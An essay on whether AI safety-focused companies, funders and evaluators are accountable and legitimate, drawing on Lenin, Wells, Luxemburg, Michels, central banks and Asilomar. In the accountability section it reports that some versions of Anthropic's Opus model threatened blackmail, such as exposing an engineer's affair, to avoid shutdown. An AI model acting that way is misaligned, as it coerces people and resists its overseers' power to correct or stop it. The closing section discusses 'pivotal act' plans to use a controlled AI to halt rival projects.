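# Holding small safety-focused groups accountable as they shape the transition to advanced AI

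## Who the safety-focused groups are, and what holding them to account means

A small number of private companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of their founders say they entered the business to make the technology safer, and a wider group of foundations, testing organisations, research institutes and campaigners states the same aim. A safety-focused group is any company, funder, institute, evaluator or network whose stated purpose is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. These groups hope to influence the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work that now needs human minds. Their leaders are not elected by the public, and people disagree about whether they have the right to steer the transition and who could correct them if they steered it badly.

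In November 2025 Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Altman runs its rival OpenAI. Amodei conceded that no one had, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. Commentators were still arguing over the exchange a year later, including Bolt (2026) in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* on 30 November 2026.

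Nobody elects the head of a car company either, but Kun (2025) points out in *Can AI be Accountable?* that a car company must let state-approved mechanics inspect its vehicles. Makers of network equipment submit to compatibility tests because customers would otherwise buy from someone else. Kun finds neither the law nor the market strong enough to reliably impose such checks on AI products, so on this view the lack of inspection matters more than the lack of an election.

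### The groups and what each can do

The companies have the most direct power because they decide what to train, how to test it, and when and to whom to release it. The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with a public purpose. Amodei oversaw research there until he left with six colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. An internal team at Anthropic stress-tests each new version of Claude, partly to learn whether it could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. This is a serious precaution, but the same company builds the model, runs the test and decides what to do about the result.

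Philanthropic funders have a less visible kind of power, since they decide which of the smaller groups can hire. The best-known example is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Companies also provide funding. Rogelberg reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political committee that favours AI safety regulation and has opposed committees backed by OpenAI's investors.

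Outside evaluators measure what models can do and publish the findings. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. An evaluator's power depends on access to models, and companies control access to unreleased ones. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work from inside government, so unlike the private evaluators, it has a minister who must answer to Parliament for it.

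Research institutes, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, supply forecasts, policy proposals and trained staff. They have no formal authority, but they help determine which dangers officials and engineers take seriously, and outsiders would struggle to trace that influence.

Advocacy groups' power is mostly the power to make demands. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but the pause did not happen. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes such pressure as "accountability-seeking" and notes that its targets may comply, concede part of the demand, deflect it or refuse.

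Groups are included in this inventory based on their stated purpose, not on a judgment of their sincerity. Some critics call Anthropic's approach "safety theater", which Amodei denies, but the company belongs in the inventory either way.

### Why a diffuse transition is hard to answer for

Many actors drive the AI transition, and none of them controls it. Scholars of public administration call a smaller version of this difficulty the problem of many hands. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens describes policies that pass through so many officials that no outsider can tell who contributed what. The officials who wrote a rule have often left before anyone sees it fail. Investigators can get around this by holding the whole organisation responsible, or by holding its head responsible and letting her deal with her subordinates.

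Those remedies are meant for cases where a single organisation is responsible. When a model causes harm, the company that trained it, an evaluator that missed the fault and a customer that deployed it carelessly may all have contributed. *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists this problem of "many hands" among the obstacles to accountability, along with corporate incentives against openness and a tendency to assign moral agency to the AI system itself.

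Competition makes matters worse because nobody decides the pace of the whole field. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Sharma and Monalisa observed in the *Indian Express* that each company can think itself responsible while the race as a whole stays irresponsible. A company may see the danger of speed and still conclude that it cannot slow down alone. Amodei said "We need to slow down" in September 2026, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Even perfect oversight of each individual company could therefore leave the speed of the race unexamined.

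Timing is another difficulty. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes accountability, such as impeachment, which operates after the fact, from checks and balances, such as a president's veto, which stop an act beforehand by requiring someone else's agreement. The prospect of later punishment can still deter people from acting badly. But Amodei has said AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years", which is one term of the US House of Representatives. Many safety-focused groups also fear outcomes that nobody could reverse. If they are right, a forum that convenes afterwards comes too late for the cases that matter most, which makes prior checks more important.

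AI companies' products can also harm people who have no influence over those companies. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to have Chinese state backing had used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies. The victims may not have owned shares in Anthropic, bought anything from it or had a vote in the country that regulates it.

### What accountability requires

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This is essentially Bovens's definition. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist.

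Kun illustrates the parts with Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced their king to grant in 1215. The barons were to elect twenty-five barons as a forum. Any four of them could take a complaint to the king and demand immediate redress. If he gave none, the twenty-five could enforce the charter with "all their might", which meant using soldiers. The example also shows that accountability requires little democracy, since the king answered to great landowners and most of his subjects had no part in it.

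Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some require only reporting and debate. Bovens thinks being held to account differs from volunteering information because consequences are possible, even if no one imposes them. Kun agrees: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Bovens interprets consequences broadly, including fines and forced resignations but also the ordeal of explaining oneself on television. He also allows the forum to leave the penalty to someone else, as when an auditor reports to a parliament. Grant and Keohane also require the parties to recognise the standard of conduct and the forum's authority to apply it. AI companies and their critics have no agreed standard for how much risk to the public is acceptable.

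Anthropic's safety report of May 2025 is a fair test because the company gave a frank account of its own model's behavior. According to Rogelberg, Anthropic disclosed that some versions of its Opus model had threatened blackmail to avoid a shutdown, for instance by exposing an engineer's affair. It also disclosed that the model had complied with dangerous requests, including one about planning a terrorist attack, a fault it said it had since fixed.

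The forum is harder to identify. Bovens requires an actor to feel obliged to give its account to a specific forum. Anthropic addressed its report to the general public, and six months later, CBS News noted, Congress had not passed any law requiring commercial AI developers to test for safety. A reader alarmed by the blackmail result could complain or stop buying from the company, but had no power to delay the model, demand the underlying records or impose a fine.

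That is a little too harsh, because publicity can hurt Anthropic. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses, according to CBS News, and those customers can leave. The company also says that it made changes and that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when retested. Such a correction resembles the last step in Kun's model of accountability, in which the system is updated after the forum has judged and imposed its sanction. But Anthropic chose the remedy, ran the new test and announced the result itself. The report is disclosure with a weak reputational penalty. It would become accountability in the full sense if an identifiable body could question the company about it and act on the answers.

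### Transparency, good intentions and legitimacy

Transparency means making information about one's conduct available to outsiders. A forum needs it, but Bovens says it is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine the information. Readers who cannot check a disclosure may also mistrust its purpose. When Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had thwarted a largely automated cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the warning as an attempt to scare legislators into regulating open-source models out of existence. An inspector with access to the records could have helped to settle the dispute in a way that a blog post could not.

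Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which people praise in an official or an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can hold someone to account. Safety-focused groups often have a reasonable claim to the virtue, but the mechanism is there for times when their good intentions come under strain. Insiders report that this happens. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

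Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, which is different from making them well. Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish having this right from being widely believed to have it. A popular company might have only the second. They add that if an institution is legitimate, people have some reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they don't think a particular rule is good. Suppose a company withholds a model that it judges too dangerous. Outsiders may agree with the decision, but their agreement does not establish that the company had the right to make it.

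Amodei seems to accept the distinction. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, November 2026) quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." He was writing about rule by machines, but the principle seems to apply equally to rule by the people who make them.

An institution need not be perfect to be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane argue that legitimacy demands less than justice does, since people disagree about justice and progress towards it needs working institutions. This matters for critics of the AI companies, because the right response to a flawed but legitimate institution is reform, whereas one with no right to its power is open to outright rejection. Accountability is also not enough to make an institution legitimate, since answering fully to its shareholders gives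 a company no right to power over anyone else.

### Answerable to whom

Grant and Keohane sort the possible forums by what entitles them to judge. In their delegation model, the powerful answer to those who entrusted them with power, and in their participation model, they answer to the people their actions affect. Most safety-focused groups are multinational firms or non-governmental organisations, which fit the delegation model badly because no body even roughly representative of the world's people ever authorised them to act.

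Owners do delegate, and they can punish by selling their shares, refusing to invest more or pressing for different managers. They usually want a return, and Amodei has spoken of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" on his company. Being accountable to owners may therefore work against the safety purpose.

Answerability to a mission is meant to correct for this. A company that answers to its mission resembles Grant and Keohane's trustee, who has wide discretion and may defy popular opinion so long as she stays within her office and serves its purpose. But some person or body has to judge whether the company has kept to its written purpose. At Anthropic, part of that job falls to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares and elect some of the directors. The arrangement is also odd because the founders wrote the purpose themselves, so the public never entrusted them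 with the office.

A government can compel testimony and impose penalties, and in a democracy its leaders face voters. But not every government penalty holds someone to account. Grant and Keohane exclude plain coercion, where the two sides recognise no common standard. That distinction is relevant to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's decision to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. In CBS News' *Full interview*, recorded hours later, Amodei called the step "retaliatory and punitive" and defended the limits his company had sought on military use of its technology.

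Of the possible forums, everyone affected is the most appealing but the least practical. If being affected were enough, Grant and Keohane remark, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at the oil exporters' cartel, OPEC. There is no global public with institutions for questioning a company, and national elections leave out foreigners. Organisations also disagree about who is accountable because they have different forums in mind. World Bank officials, who answer to governments, see campaigning organisations as accountable to nobody, while the campaigners say the same of the Bank because it does not answer to the poor people its policies affect. An AI company with demanding investors and an advocacy group that claims to speak for humanity could likewise call each other unaccountable and both be right.

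The dispute over who should steer the transition has four positions. The first is that a small, well-informed group should lead, because the danger is close and few people understand it. The second, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo has developed through his idea of structural power-seeking, is that groups should not try to control the outcome at all, because those that gather power for good ends can become a danger themselves. The third, held by critics such as Lovely (2026), is that the public should decide. Lovely writes in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that "No one voted for this", referring to the race to build machines that replace people. The fourth is that elected government should set the limits and the companies should work within them, whatever their own judgement of the risks.

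## Older arguments for and against vanguards and rule by experts

Well before AI, small groups claimed to understand a historic change better than the people it affected, and offered to lead those people through it. Political writers call such a group a vanguard. Critics have long asked what happens to a vanguard once it has power, and whether knowing more gives anyone a right to that power.

### Lenin's case for a vanguard

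In March 1902 Vladimir Lenin, a Russian Marxist in exile, published *What Is to Be Done?*, which attacked fellow socialists he called Economists. They wanted to focus on wages and factory conditions and expected political demands to grow out of that struggle, but Lenin thought such demands would never go far enough.

Lenin accepted that Russian workers had already learned a good deal unaided. Earlier rebels had smashed machines in desperation, whereas the strikers of the 1890s chose their moment, made definite demands and discussed what had happened in other places. But he thought workers learned mainly from strikes about their employers and their own need for a union and better labour laws. To replace the system instead of getting a better price for their labour, they also needed to understand how all the classes in the country stood in relation to the state, which strikes did not teach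 them. That knowledge would have to come to them "from without". Socialist theory had itself come from educated members of the propertied classes, including Marx and Engels.

Lenin supported this with a long quotation from Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German socialists. Kautsky was answering critics who pointed out that England had the most developed capitalism and yet seemed the furthest from socialism. He replied that class struggle does not produce socialist ideas by itself, because those ideas rest on scientific knowledge, which in his day educated people had and workers did not.

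Lenin also argued that workers whom socialists left alone would absorb bourgeois ideology instead of arriving at independent views. Bourgeois ideology, he said, was older than socialism, more fully developed, and had far more newspapers and other means of spreading. He therefore said socialists had "to combat spontaneity". The same reasoning can apply outside Marxism, since anyone who believes that events are drifting towards a bad outcome will regard standing aside as a way of helping it along.

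Lenin's argument has a serious weakness, though. If workers rejected socialist leadership, he could blame bourgeois influence, so their disagreement gave him little reason to reconsider. A group that can explain away every objection like this loses one of its main ways of finding out that it is wrong.

Lenin argued separately about how the vanguard should organise itself, and based that argument on the conditions of police rule. He said a democratic organisation needs full publicity and elections to every office. He admired the German system, where party members could follow a politician's whole career in the press and at public meetings, and where a politician felt the effects of his own mistakes. In Russia a revolutionary had to hide his identity from nine out of ten of his voters. Under those conditions, Lenin wrote, broad democracy was a "useless and harmful toy" that would mostly help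 the police. He proposed strict secrecy, careful selection of members and professional training instead. Comrades who trusted one another completely would hold each other to account in place of democratic control, and would "stop at nothing" to get rid of an unworthy member.

O'Toole, a sympathetic reader, points out that Lenin was not unusual in wanting activists to avoid capture, since police raids had stripped workers of their leaders. He complains that the "from without" passages have helped those who portray Lenin as an elitist. Some of Lenin's text supports O'Toole. Lenin wanted the party to pay gifted workers to leave the factory and become full-time revolutionaries alongside the intellectuals. He also said that it was not enough for socialists to call themselves the vanguard, and that they had to act in a way that obliged other groups to recognise them as the vanguard.

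Even on this generous reading, only a leader's own comrades could question or remove him. Lenin defended that arrangement by arguing that nothing better was possible under the tsar. So his defence does not apply where people can publish, meet and vote freely, as he himself said of Germany.

### Wells's network without a party

H. G. Wells, the English novelist, wanted an informed minority to lead but disliked almost everything about Lenin's method of achieving this. In *The Open Conspiracy*, Wells (1928) dismissed the idea that the poor would rise and build a new order, and described Soviet Russia as a country where a "small oligarchy" ruled behind a creed. He expected to find useful people in every class. Among bankers, for instance, he saw some who extort, many who follow routine and a few who are curious about what banking is for, and he wanted the curious ones.

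These people would form small groups all over the world, with no founder and no headquarters. They would share a few broad commitments, such as treating existing governments as provisional and working for a world authority over credit, transport and staple goods. They would set up temporary associations for particular jobs, joining them much as an investor buys shares in a company, "with a subscription and not with their whole capital". Wells expected the movement to grow until it became the directing body of the world, rather than hand power to somebody else at the end.

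He was much more worried than Lenin about what leaders do when nobody is looking. "Man is an imperfect animal and never quite trustworthy in the dark", he wrote, and he included himself. He thought the conspiracy would be "lost if it goes underground", so it had to declare its aims from the start and accept open criticism at every stage, even where this slowed it down or lost it a tactical advantage. He also thought a movement that merely seized the world's governments might achieve the exact opposite of its aim, because the purpose of unity was to free people to think and experiment.

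Wells said that critics should be powerful enough to "modify or supersede" whatever was going wrong, but he did not say how. He thought a parliament of mankind unworkable in a world of many languages, and he loathed committee procedure, comparing people who enjoy by-laws and votes to bugs in old wallpaper. Yet critics usually use by-laws and votes to remove a leader who wants to stay. His answer to the charge of coercion is also weak. He compared the planned world economic bureau to a map, which people obey although it imposes no will on anyone. But a traveller can ignore a map, while a factory that the bureau passed over could not ignore its decision, because the bureau would "apportion productive activities and control distribution".

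Today's safety-focused groups look more like Wells's network than Lenin's party. They are separate organisations with overlapping ideas, they publish a great deal, and no central committee directs them. They also share that network's weak accountability, because outsiders can read what they publish but mostly cannot remove their leaders.

### How leadership by a few goes wrong

Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born revolutionary active in the German socialist party, answered Lenin in 1904 in *Organizational Questions of the Russian Social Democracy*. She read his second book on organisation as giving his party's Central Committee the right to appoint every local committee and to dissolve any of them without appeal. She objected that the Central Committee would become "the only thinking element in the party" and that everyone else would merely carry out its decisions.

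Her main argument was that movements learn by trying things. She cited the turning points of the previous decade in Russia: the St Petersburg strike of 1896, the student demonstrations of 1901 and the general strike in Rostov-on-Don in 1903. No leader had planned any of them. People on the spot tried something that worked, and the socialist organisations caught up afterwards. She thought a powerful centre would have made things worse by setting cautious officials against an eager crowd. She also thought leading bodies become attached to whatever last succeeded. German socialists had become so good at parliamentary politics that they refused to discuss what they would do if the government abolished the general right to vote.

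Luxemburg accepted central direction in principle, and wanted a single party for the whole Russian Empire, controlled by the majority of its members. In the essay's second part, which also circulates as *Leninism or Marxism?*, she allowed that strict discipline could protect a party that already had a strong core of politically experienced workers. Written rules could enforce what those workers wanted but could not replace them. In a young movement without such a core, she argued, tight control would put the workers under the same ambitious intellectuals that Lenin distrusted. She ended by claiming that the errors of a genuinely revolutionary movement are "infinitely more fruitful than the infallibility of the cleverest Central Committee".

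Lenin replied that he had never held the view Rosa Luxemburg attacked, and that his opponents inside the party had accused him of making the Central Committee too weak. He may have been right about his own intentions, but her argument is about how any such committee would affect a movement's ability to learn. It assumes that the movement survives its errors. Someone who fears an irreversible disaster will not find mistakes fruitful, which is the main reason her argument cannot simply be applied to AI.

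In *Our Political Tasks*, published in the same year, Leon Trotsky objected to party committees acting in the workers' name. He complained that local committees had lost touch with workers and did little except print leaflets. He contrasted this with a strike by cigarette makers in Odessa in 1896. The strikers had built up a fund, worked out when the manufacturers' stocks would run low, and seated waverers among the committed at shared meals. Workers who only received leaflets were, as Trotsky put it, objects of policy and not its subjects, whereas the strikers had learned to act together by organising the strike themselves.

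Trotsky went on to predict that the party's organisation would substitute itself for the party, then the Central Committee for the organisation, and finally a dictator for the Central Committee. Later writers often add an earlier step, in which the party replaces the working class. That step fits his complaint about the committees, though his famous sentence begins with substitution within the party. At each step, a smaller body claims to speak for a larger one that has stopped taking part, and no one needs to have bad motives. Cliff explains that, as a safeguard, Trotsky wanted a broad party on the Western European model, run democratically and controlled by the workers.

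Trotsky made his prediction as a partisan. Cliff, in *Trotsky*, places him on the shadow committee that the Mensheviks set up in 1903 to fight Lenin's faction, and other Mensheviks made similar accusations. The prediction deserves attention because later events matched it so closely, and because Trotsky himself forgot it and joined Lenin's party in 1917.

Robert Michels, a German sociologist, thought the problem extended far beyond conspirators. In *Political Parties* (1911) he studied mainly the German Social Democrats, a large legal party that held elections and believed in equality, and found that a small group of officials ran it. Thousands of members cannot meet every week to make decisions, so they appoint officials to do it. The officials learn how to negotiate, draft and manage money, and soon the members cannot easily do without them. The officials also control the party newspaper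 and know what is in the files, while most members are busy and rather grateful to have the work done for them. An official who used to be a factory worker would lose his salary and standing along with his post, so he becomes careful with the organisation and tends to treat its survival as the goal. Michels called this pattern the iron law of oligarchy.

"Law" is too strong a word for Michels's claim, because there are exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes one in the American printers' union, where two standing parties competed for office and regularly unseated each other. Printers earned good wages, so a defeated leader could return to his trade without ruin. Members also had clubs and friendships that the leadership did not control. The exception supports Michels's account of the causes, since no small group held power permanently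 where rivals had their own organisation and losing office was bearable.

### The ban on factions in 1921

Lenin's party, the Bolsheviks, took power in Russia in 1917 and renamed itself the Communist Party the next year. In March 1921 its tenth congress, with Trotsky's support, ordered every internal group with its own platform to dissolve or face expulsion. A secret clause let the leadership expel even members of the Central Committee by a two-thirds vote.

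Events then came close to the sequence Trotsky had described in 1904. Joseph Stalin became general secretary in 1922 and used the post to place supporters throughout the party. Critics who tried to organise against him were now guilty of forming a faction. The leadership published the secret clause in 1924, during its campaign against Trotsky, and expelled him in 1927. Luxemburg's argument fits the next few years even better. Nikolai Bukharin, one of the party's best-known theorists, warned in 1928 and 1929 against taking grain from peasants by force. The party condemned his views as a deviation and removed him from its top committee. Forced collectivisation went ahead, and millions of people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933.

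Causes other than the 1902 pamphlet also contributed to this. The party had just fought a civil war in which millions died. Industry had collapsed, workers had left the cities in search of food, and peasants were in revolt in several provinces. During the congress, sailors at the Kronstadt naval base were in armed rebellion, and some delegates left to help put it down. Russia had little experience of legal opposition, and Stalin's character made a large difference. The party had also argued openly before then, despite the doctrine. Alexander Rabinowitch showed in *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976) that the party of 1917 was large, loosely run and quarrelsome. In 1918 its left wing published its own journal attacking Lenin's peace treaty with Germany.

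These causes explain well why delegates voted for the ban, but they explain less well why it outlasted the emergency. Lenin seems not to have wanted to silence dissent within the party permanently. He opposed an amendment that would have stopped members from ever again electing a congress by rival platforms, arguing that the party might need to do so if it faced a fundamental disagreement. But the resolution had no expiry date, and nobody outside the party could insist on one. The Bolsheviks had already dispersed the elected Constituent Assembly in January 1918 and driven most rival parties out of public life, so by 1921 argument among Communists was the last effective check on the leadership.

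The German party Michels studied is a fair comparison. Its officials had plenty of power over their members, but they still had to face voters, courts and other parties, so they could dominate the party without dominating the country. This suggests a narrower lesson than "vanguards become dictatorships": oligarchy inside an organisation is common and often bearable, but it becomes far more dangerous when nobody outside can stop the organisation either.

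### Whether knowledge gives a right to rule

The objections so far concern how power affects a leading group. A defender could answer that a better-designed group would avoid these failures. Philosophers have therefore asked whether even wise and honest experts would be entitled to govern.

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the American political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by the best qualified "guardianship" and treated it as democracy's most formidable rival. The idea goes back to Plato, who compared the state to a ship that needs a trained navigator. It appeals to common sense, since nobody wants passengers to vote on how to land an aeroplane. Dahl replied that we consult pilots and doctors, but we choose the destination and can leave the doctor's care. A patient who takes a doctor's advice delegates a task and can take it back, but a people under guardians would have given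 up that power.

Dahl also doubted that the necessary knowledge exists. Governing well takes technical understanding, a grasp of what is good for people, and the will to act on it. A physicist may understand nuclear weapons without knowing better than anyone else how many lives a country should risk to deter an attack. Most large decisions mix facts with judgements about values and about how much risk is acceptable, and he saw no science that settles those judgements. Guardians would also have to know the interests of people very unlike themselves, and those people could no longer correct them. He added the practical difficulty that somebody has to choose the guardians and decide when they have failed.

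In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepted that political questions can have right answers and that some people know those answers better than others, but he denied that this entitles them to rule. "You might be correct," he wrote, "but what makes you boss?" Estlund thought that power over others needs a justification all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. Lincoln Cannon's *The Vanguardism Trap* objects to a similar step from clear thinking to authority when it charges rationalists who would centralise control of AI with vanguardism. Estlund added that any educated elite might share a hidden bias, perhaps through class or race, that cancels out the benefit of its education, and that one may reasonably suspect this without being able to prove it.

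In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions, and that epistocracy, a system that gives more weight to knowledgeable people, might respect that right better than democracy does. He compares voters to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence, which wrongs the defendant even if he turns out to be guilty. Voters, he argues, also exercise power over other people's lives, and many of them know very little about what they are deciding. Majority rule therefore needs a justification too, just as rule by experts does.

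His proposals are milder than the word suggests. One would give extra votes to citizens who pass a test of basic political knowledge. Another would keep ordinary elections but add a council of people who had passed a demanding exam, which could block laws but not make them. A third would survey all voters on what they want and what they know, then estimate statistically what the same public would choose if it were better informed. The third proposal partly answers Estlund's worry about bias, because the calculation can correct for informed people tending to be richer and whiter than average.

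The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can be trusted to define competence. Officials in the American South once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Brennan knows this history and replies that people can also abuse democratic institutions, so the comparison should be between realistic versions of both. That is reasonable, but no country has tried his system, and he concedes that the case for it depends on whether it works better in practice. He also offers little support to a group that appoints itself, because everything he proposes uses a public test, open to all, under a constitution that still protects rights. A company whose founders decide that they are the competent ones meets neither his standard nor Dahl's.

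### Central banks

Democracies give unelected experts real power in some fields. The usual example is the central bank, which sets interest rates. Elected politicians are tempted to cut rates before an election and deal with the inflation later, so many countries let a committee of specialists decide.

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set demanding conditions for delegating power to an independent agency. Legislators must be able to state the goal clearly enough to tell whether the agency has met it. The public's preferences about that goal should be fairly settled. There should be a real commitment problem, meaning that without delegation politicians would abandon a policy that they and the public want to keep. The agency's tools should be known to work, and there should be enough outside experts to check its reasoning. It should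 not make major choices about who gains and who loses, or about a society's basic values. The legislature must be able to supervise the agency and judge whether the arrangement still makes sense.

The Bank of England is an example of experts holding power that elected officials limit and can take back. The government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank's committee chooses the interest rate. Committee members serve fixed terms, and the committee publishes how each of them voted. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter explaining why, and members of Parliament question him in public. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can take the decision back for a limited period, and Parliament can repeal the Bank's independence with an ordinary law.

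None of this guarantees good results. When British inflation passed 11% in October 2022, the governor wrote the required letters and faced questions, but no minister dismissed anyone. Central banks have also gone beyond their original task. After the 2008 financial crisis, they bought vast amounts of government bonds, which raised the price of assets that mostly belonged to the better off. Tucker himself worries that they have gathered more power than the old argument for independence can justify. But critics can point to a written goal and a legislature with the authority to change it.

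AI safety is currently a poor candidate for this kind of delegation under Tucker's conditions. There is no agreed measure of acceptable risk, public preferences are unsettled, experts dispute whether the available methods work, and the choices affect the distribution of wealth and power. There may well be a commitment problem, since companies and governments that favour caution face pressure to abandon it. That is a reason for a democracy to set up an independent body with a narrow task, but it does not show that any existing company or institute should take on that role.

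### Asilomar and the pause in genetic research

The scientists who paused genetic research in the 1970s are a closer parallel to the safety-focused groups than central bankers are. The scientists acted first, on their own authority, while central bankers receive their power from a legislature.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including ones that would spread resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most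 of the work, with stricter safety precautions for experiments judged more dangerous, and to keep deferring the most hazardous ones.

Control then moved to a public body, the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research. It had set up an advisory committee, and in 1976 it issued guidelines based partly on the Asilomar recommendations. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding. Officials relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that the feared accidents were not happening.

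Critics objected that the organisers had invited a few lawyers and some journalists but that environmental groups and the general public had no representatives. The activist group Science for the People argued that technicians and other laboratory workers, who would be the first to fall ill, should share in the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained a few months later that scientists had made public policy in private. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha criticise how the organisers defined the problem. On this view, the experts' greatest power was choosing which questions to consider. They chose laboratory safety, a problem biologists were well placed to solve, and left aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings.

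The handover also had gaps. The guidelines bound researchers who took federal money, while private companies followed them voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health was now restricting the same research it was supposed to promote. Congress considered several bills to regulate the field and passed none. Some of the public consultation that Asilomar lacked happened locally. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused the riskier work planned at Harvard and appointed a board of residents to study it. The residents, none of them specialists in the field, heard from both sides for months, then allowed the research with extra precautions.

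It is hard to say how much credit the scientists deserve for the absence of disasters, because the experiments may have been safer than they feared. They also had an easier task than AI companies do. The research was mostly academic, few people stood to profit from it immediately, and the community was small enough to see who was cheating. Still, the scientists could properly impose the pause on themselves. Kennedy's objection applied more strongly to their decision about when to start again, because outsiders would bear part of the risk of resuming.

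### What kept expert power within limits

The central bankers and the biologists had narrow mandates. Outsiders can notice when experts go beyond a narrow mandate, as they did when central banks began buying bonds. Lenin's party aimed to abolish a whole social order, and Wells's network aimed to direct the world, so almost nothing lay outside their task. "Making sure that advanced AI goes well" is closer in breadth to those aims than to a 2% inflation target.

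Tolerating dissent is how leaders hear about errors they have reasons not to notice. The experience of the printers' union and the Communist Party suggests that critics need their own organisation, information and income as well as permission to disagree. An employee who may criticise the leadership in an internal meeting, but would lose her livelihood if she did so in public, is in a weak position to correct it.

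People outside a group must have the power to remove its members. Lenin trusted comrades to expel the unworthy, and the leadership eventually used expulsion against its critics. At the Bank of England, people whom the committee does not appoint can remove its members. Nobody could dismiss the organisers at Asilomar, but this mattered less because their authority lasted only as long as other scientists chose to follow them.

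An end date matters because emergencies rarely have a clear end. The Roman republic gave dictators sweeping powers for at most six months, and for centuries they stepped down, usually early. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit, and Julius Caesar had the Senate make him dictator for life. Both men had armies, and the Senate could not enforce the six-month limit.

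## The case for a small informed group taking the lead

People who want a small group to lead the AI transition argue that the danger is close, no competent public authority is dealing with it, and somebody has to act. They rarely claim that experts have a right to rule. They disagree about how much power these circumstances justify. Some would let a group take one drastic step to prevent a catastrophe, others want careful people to build frontier models themselves, and others want the leading companies to slow down together.

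### Acting because nobody else will

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about AI since the early 2000s. He thinks an AI system much more capable than people would probably kill everyone, because nobody yet knows how to control what such a system pursues. In 2022 he argued that the job of preventing catastrophe falls to whoever is there when such a system can be built. He granted that a competent worldwide effort to steer the technology would be better, but no such effort existed and he had little faith in committees.

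Soares and his colleagues call the drastic step a pivotal act, a single decisive action by a small group, meant to end the danger from badly built AI. In the versions they discuss, a group builds a powerful system it can control, then uses it to stop anyone else from building an uncontrollable one. Building its own system safely would not be enough, because a careless rival could still build a dangerous one a few months later.

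Soares agrees with the objection that so few people should not control everyone's fate. He argues that it would have been a disaster if the ancient Romans had fixed their morality in place forever, and he sees no reason to trust today's values more, including his own. He therefore thinks the group should prevent the catastrophe, make no lasting decisions while it is under pressure, and leave the larger questions about what the future should be like to a process that lets people change their minds over generations.

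He is fairly optimistic about this handover because, once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, people can take as long as they like to decide what comes next. He also thinks that any group able to build such a system safely would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that serious researchers in the field already want to avoid imposing their values.

These are reasons to trust particular people, much as Lenin trusted his comrades, and outsiders can do nothing if that trust turns out to be misplaced. The scientists at Asilomar did let a public body take over, but that body paid for much of their research. A group that had carried out a pivotal act could stop anyone from challenging it, so only its good faith would make it hand over power. Preventing catastrophe is also hard to separate from deciding the future. Whoever forbids everyone else to build powerful AI must make political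 choices about what counts as powerful, who may do research and how closely to monitor researchers.

### What the plan does to the group and its rivals

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that planning to shut down every other AI project by force does harm long before anyone carries out the plan. A group with this plan has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Those people will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which will notice and stop helping. As the group grows, trust inside it also suffers, because its members no longer all know each other and a new colleague who disagrees starts to look like an outsider.

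The effect on rivals may be worse, because a plan meant to end a dangerous race could speed it up. A company that believes a competitor intends to shut it down has a reason to work faster and in secret, and a government might want to seize the project first.

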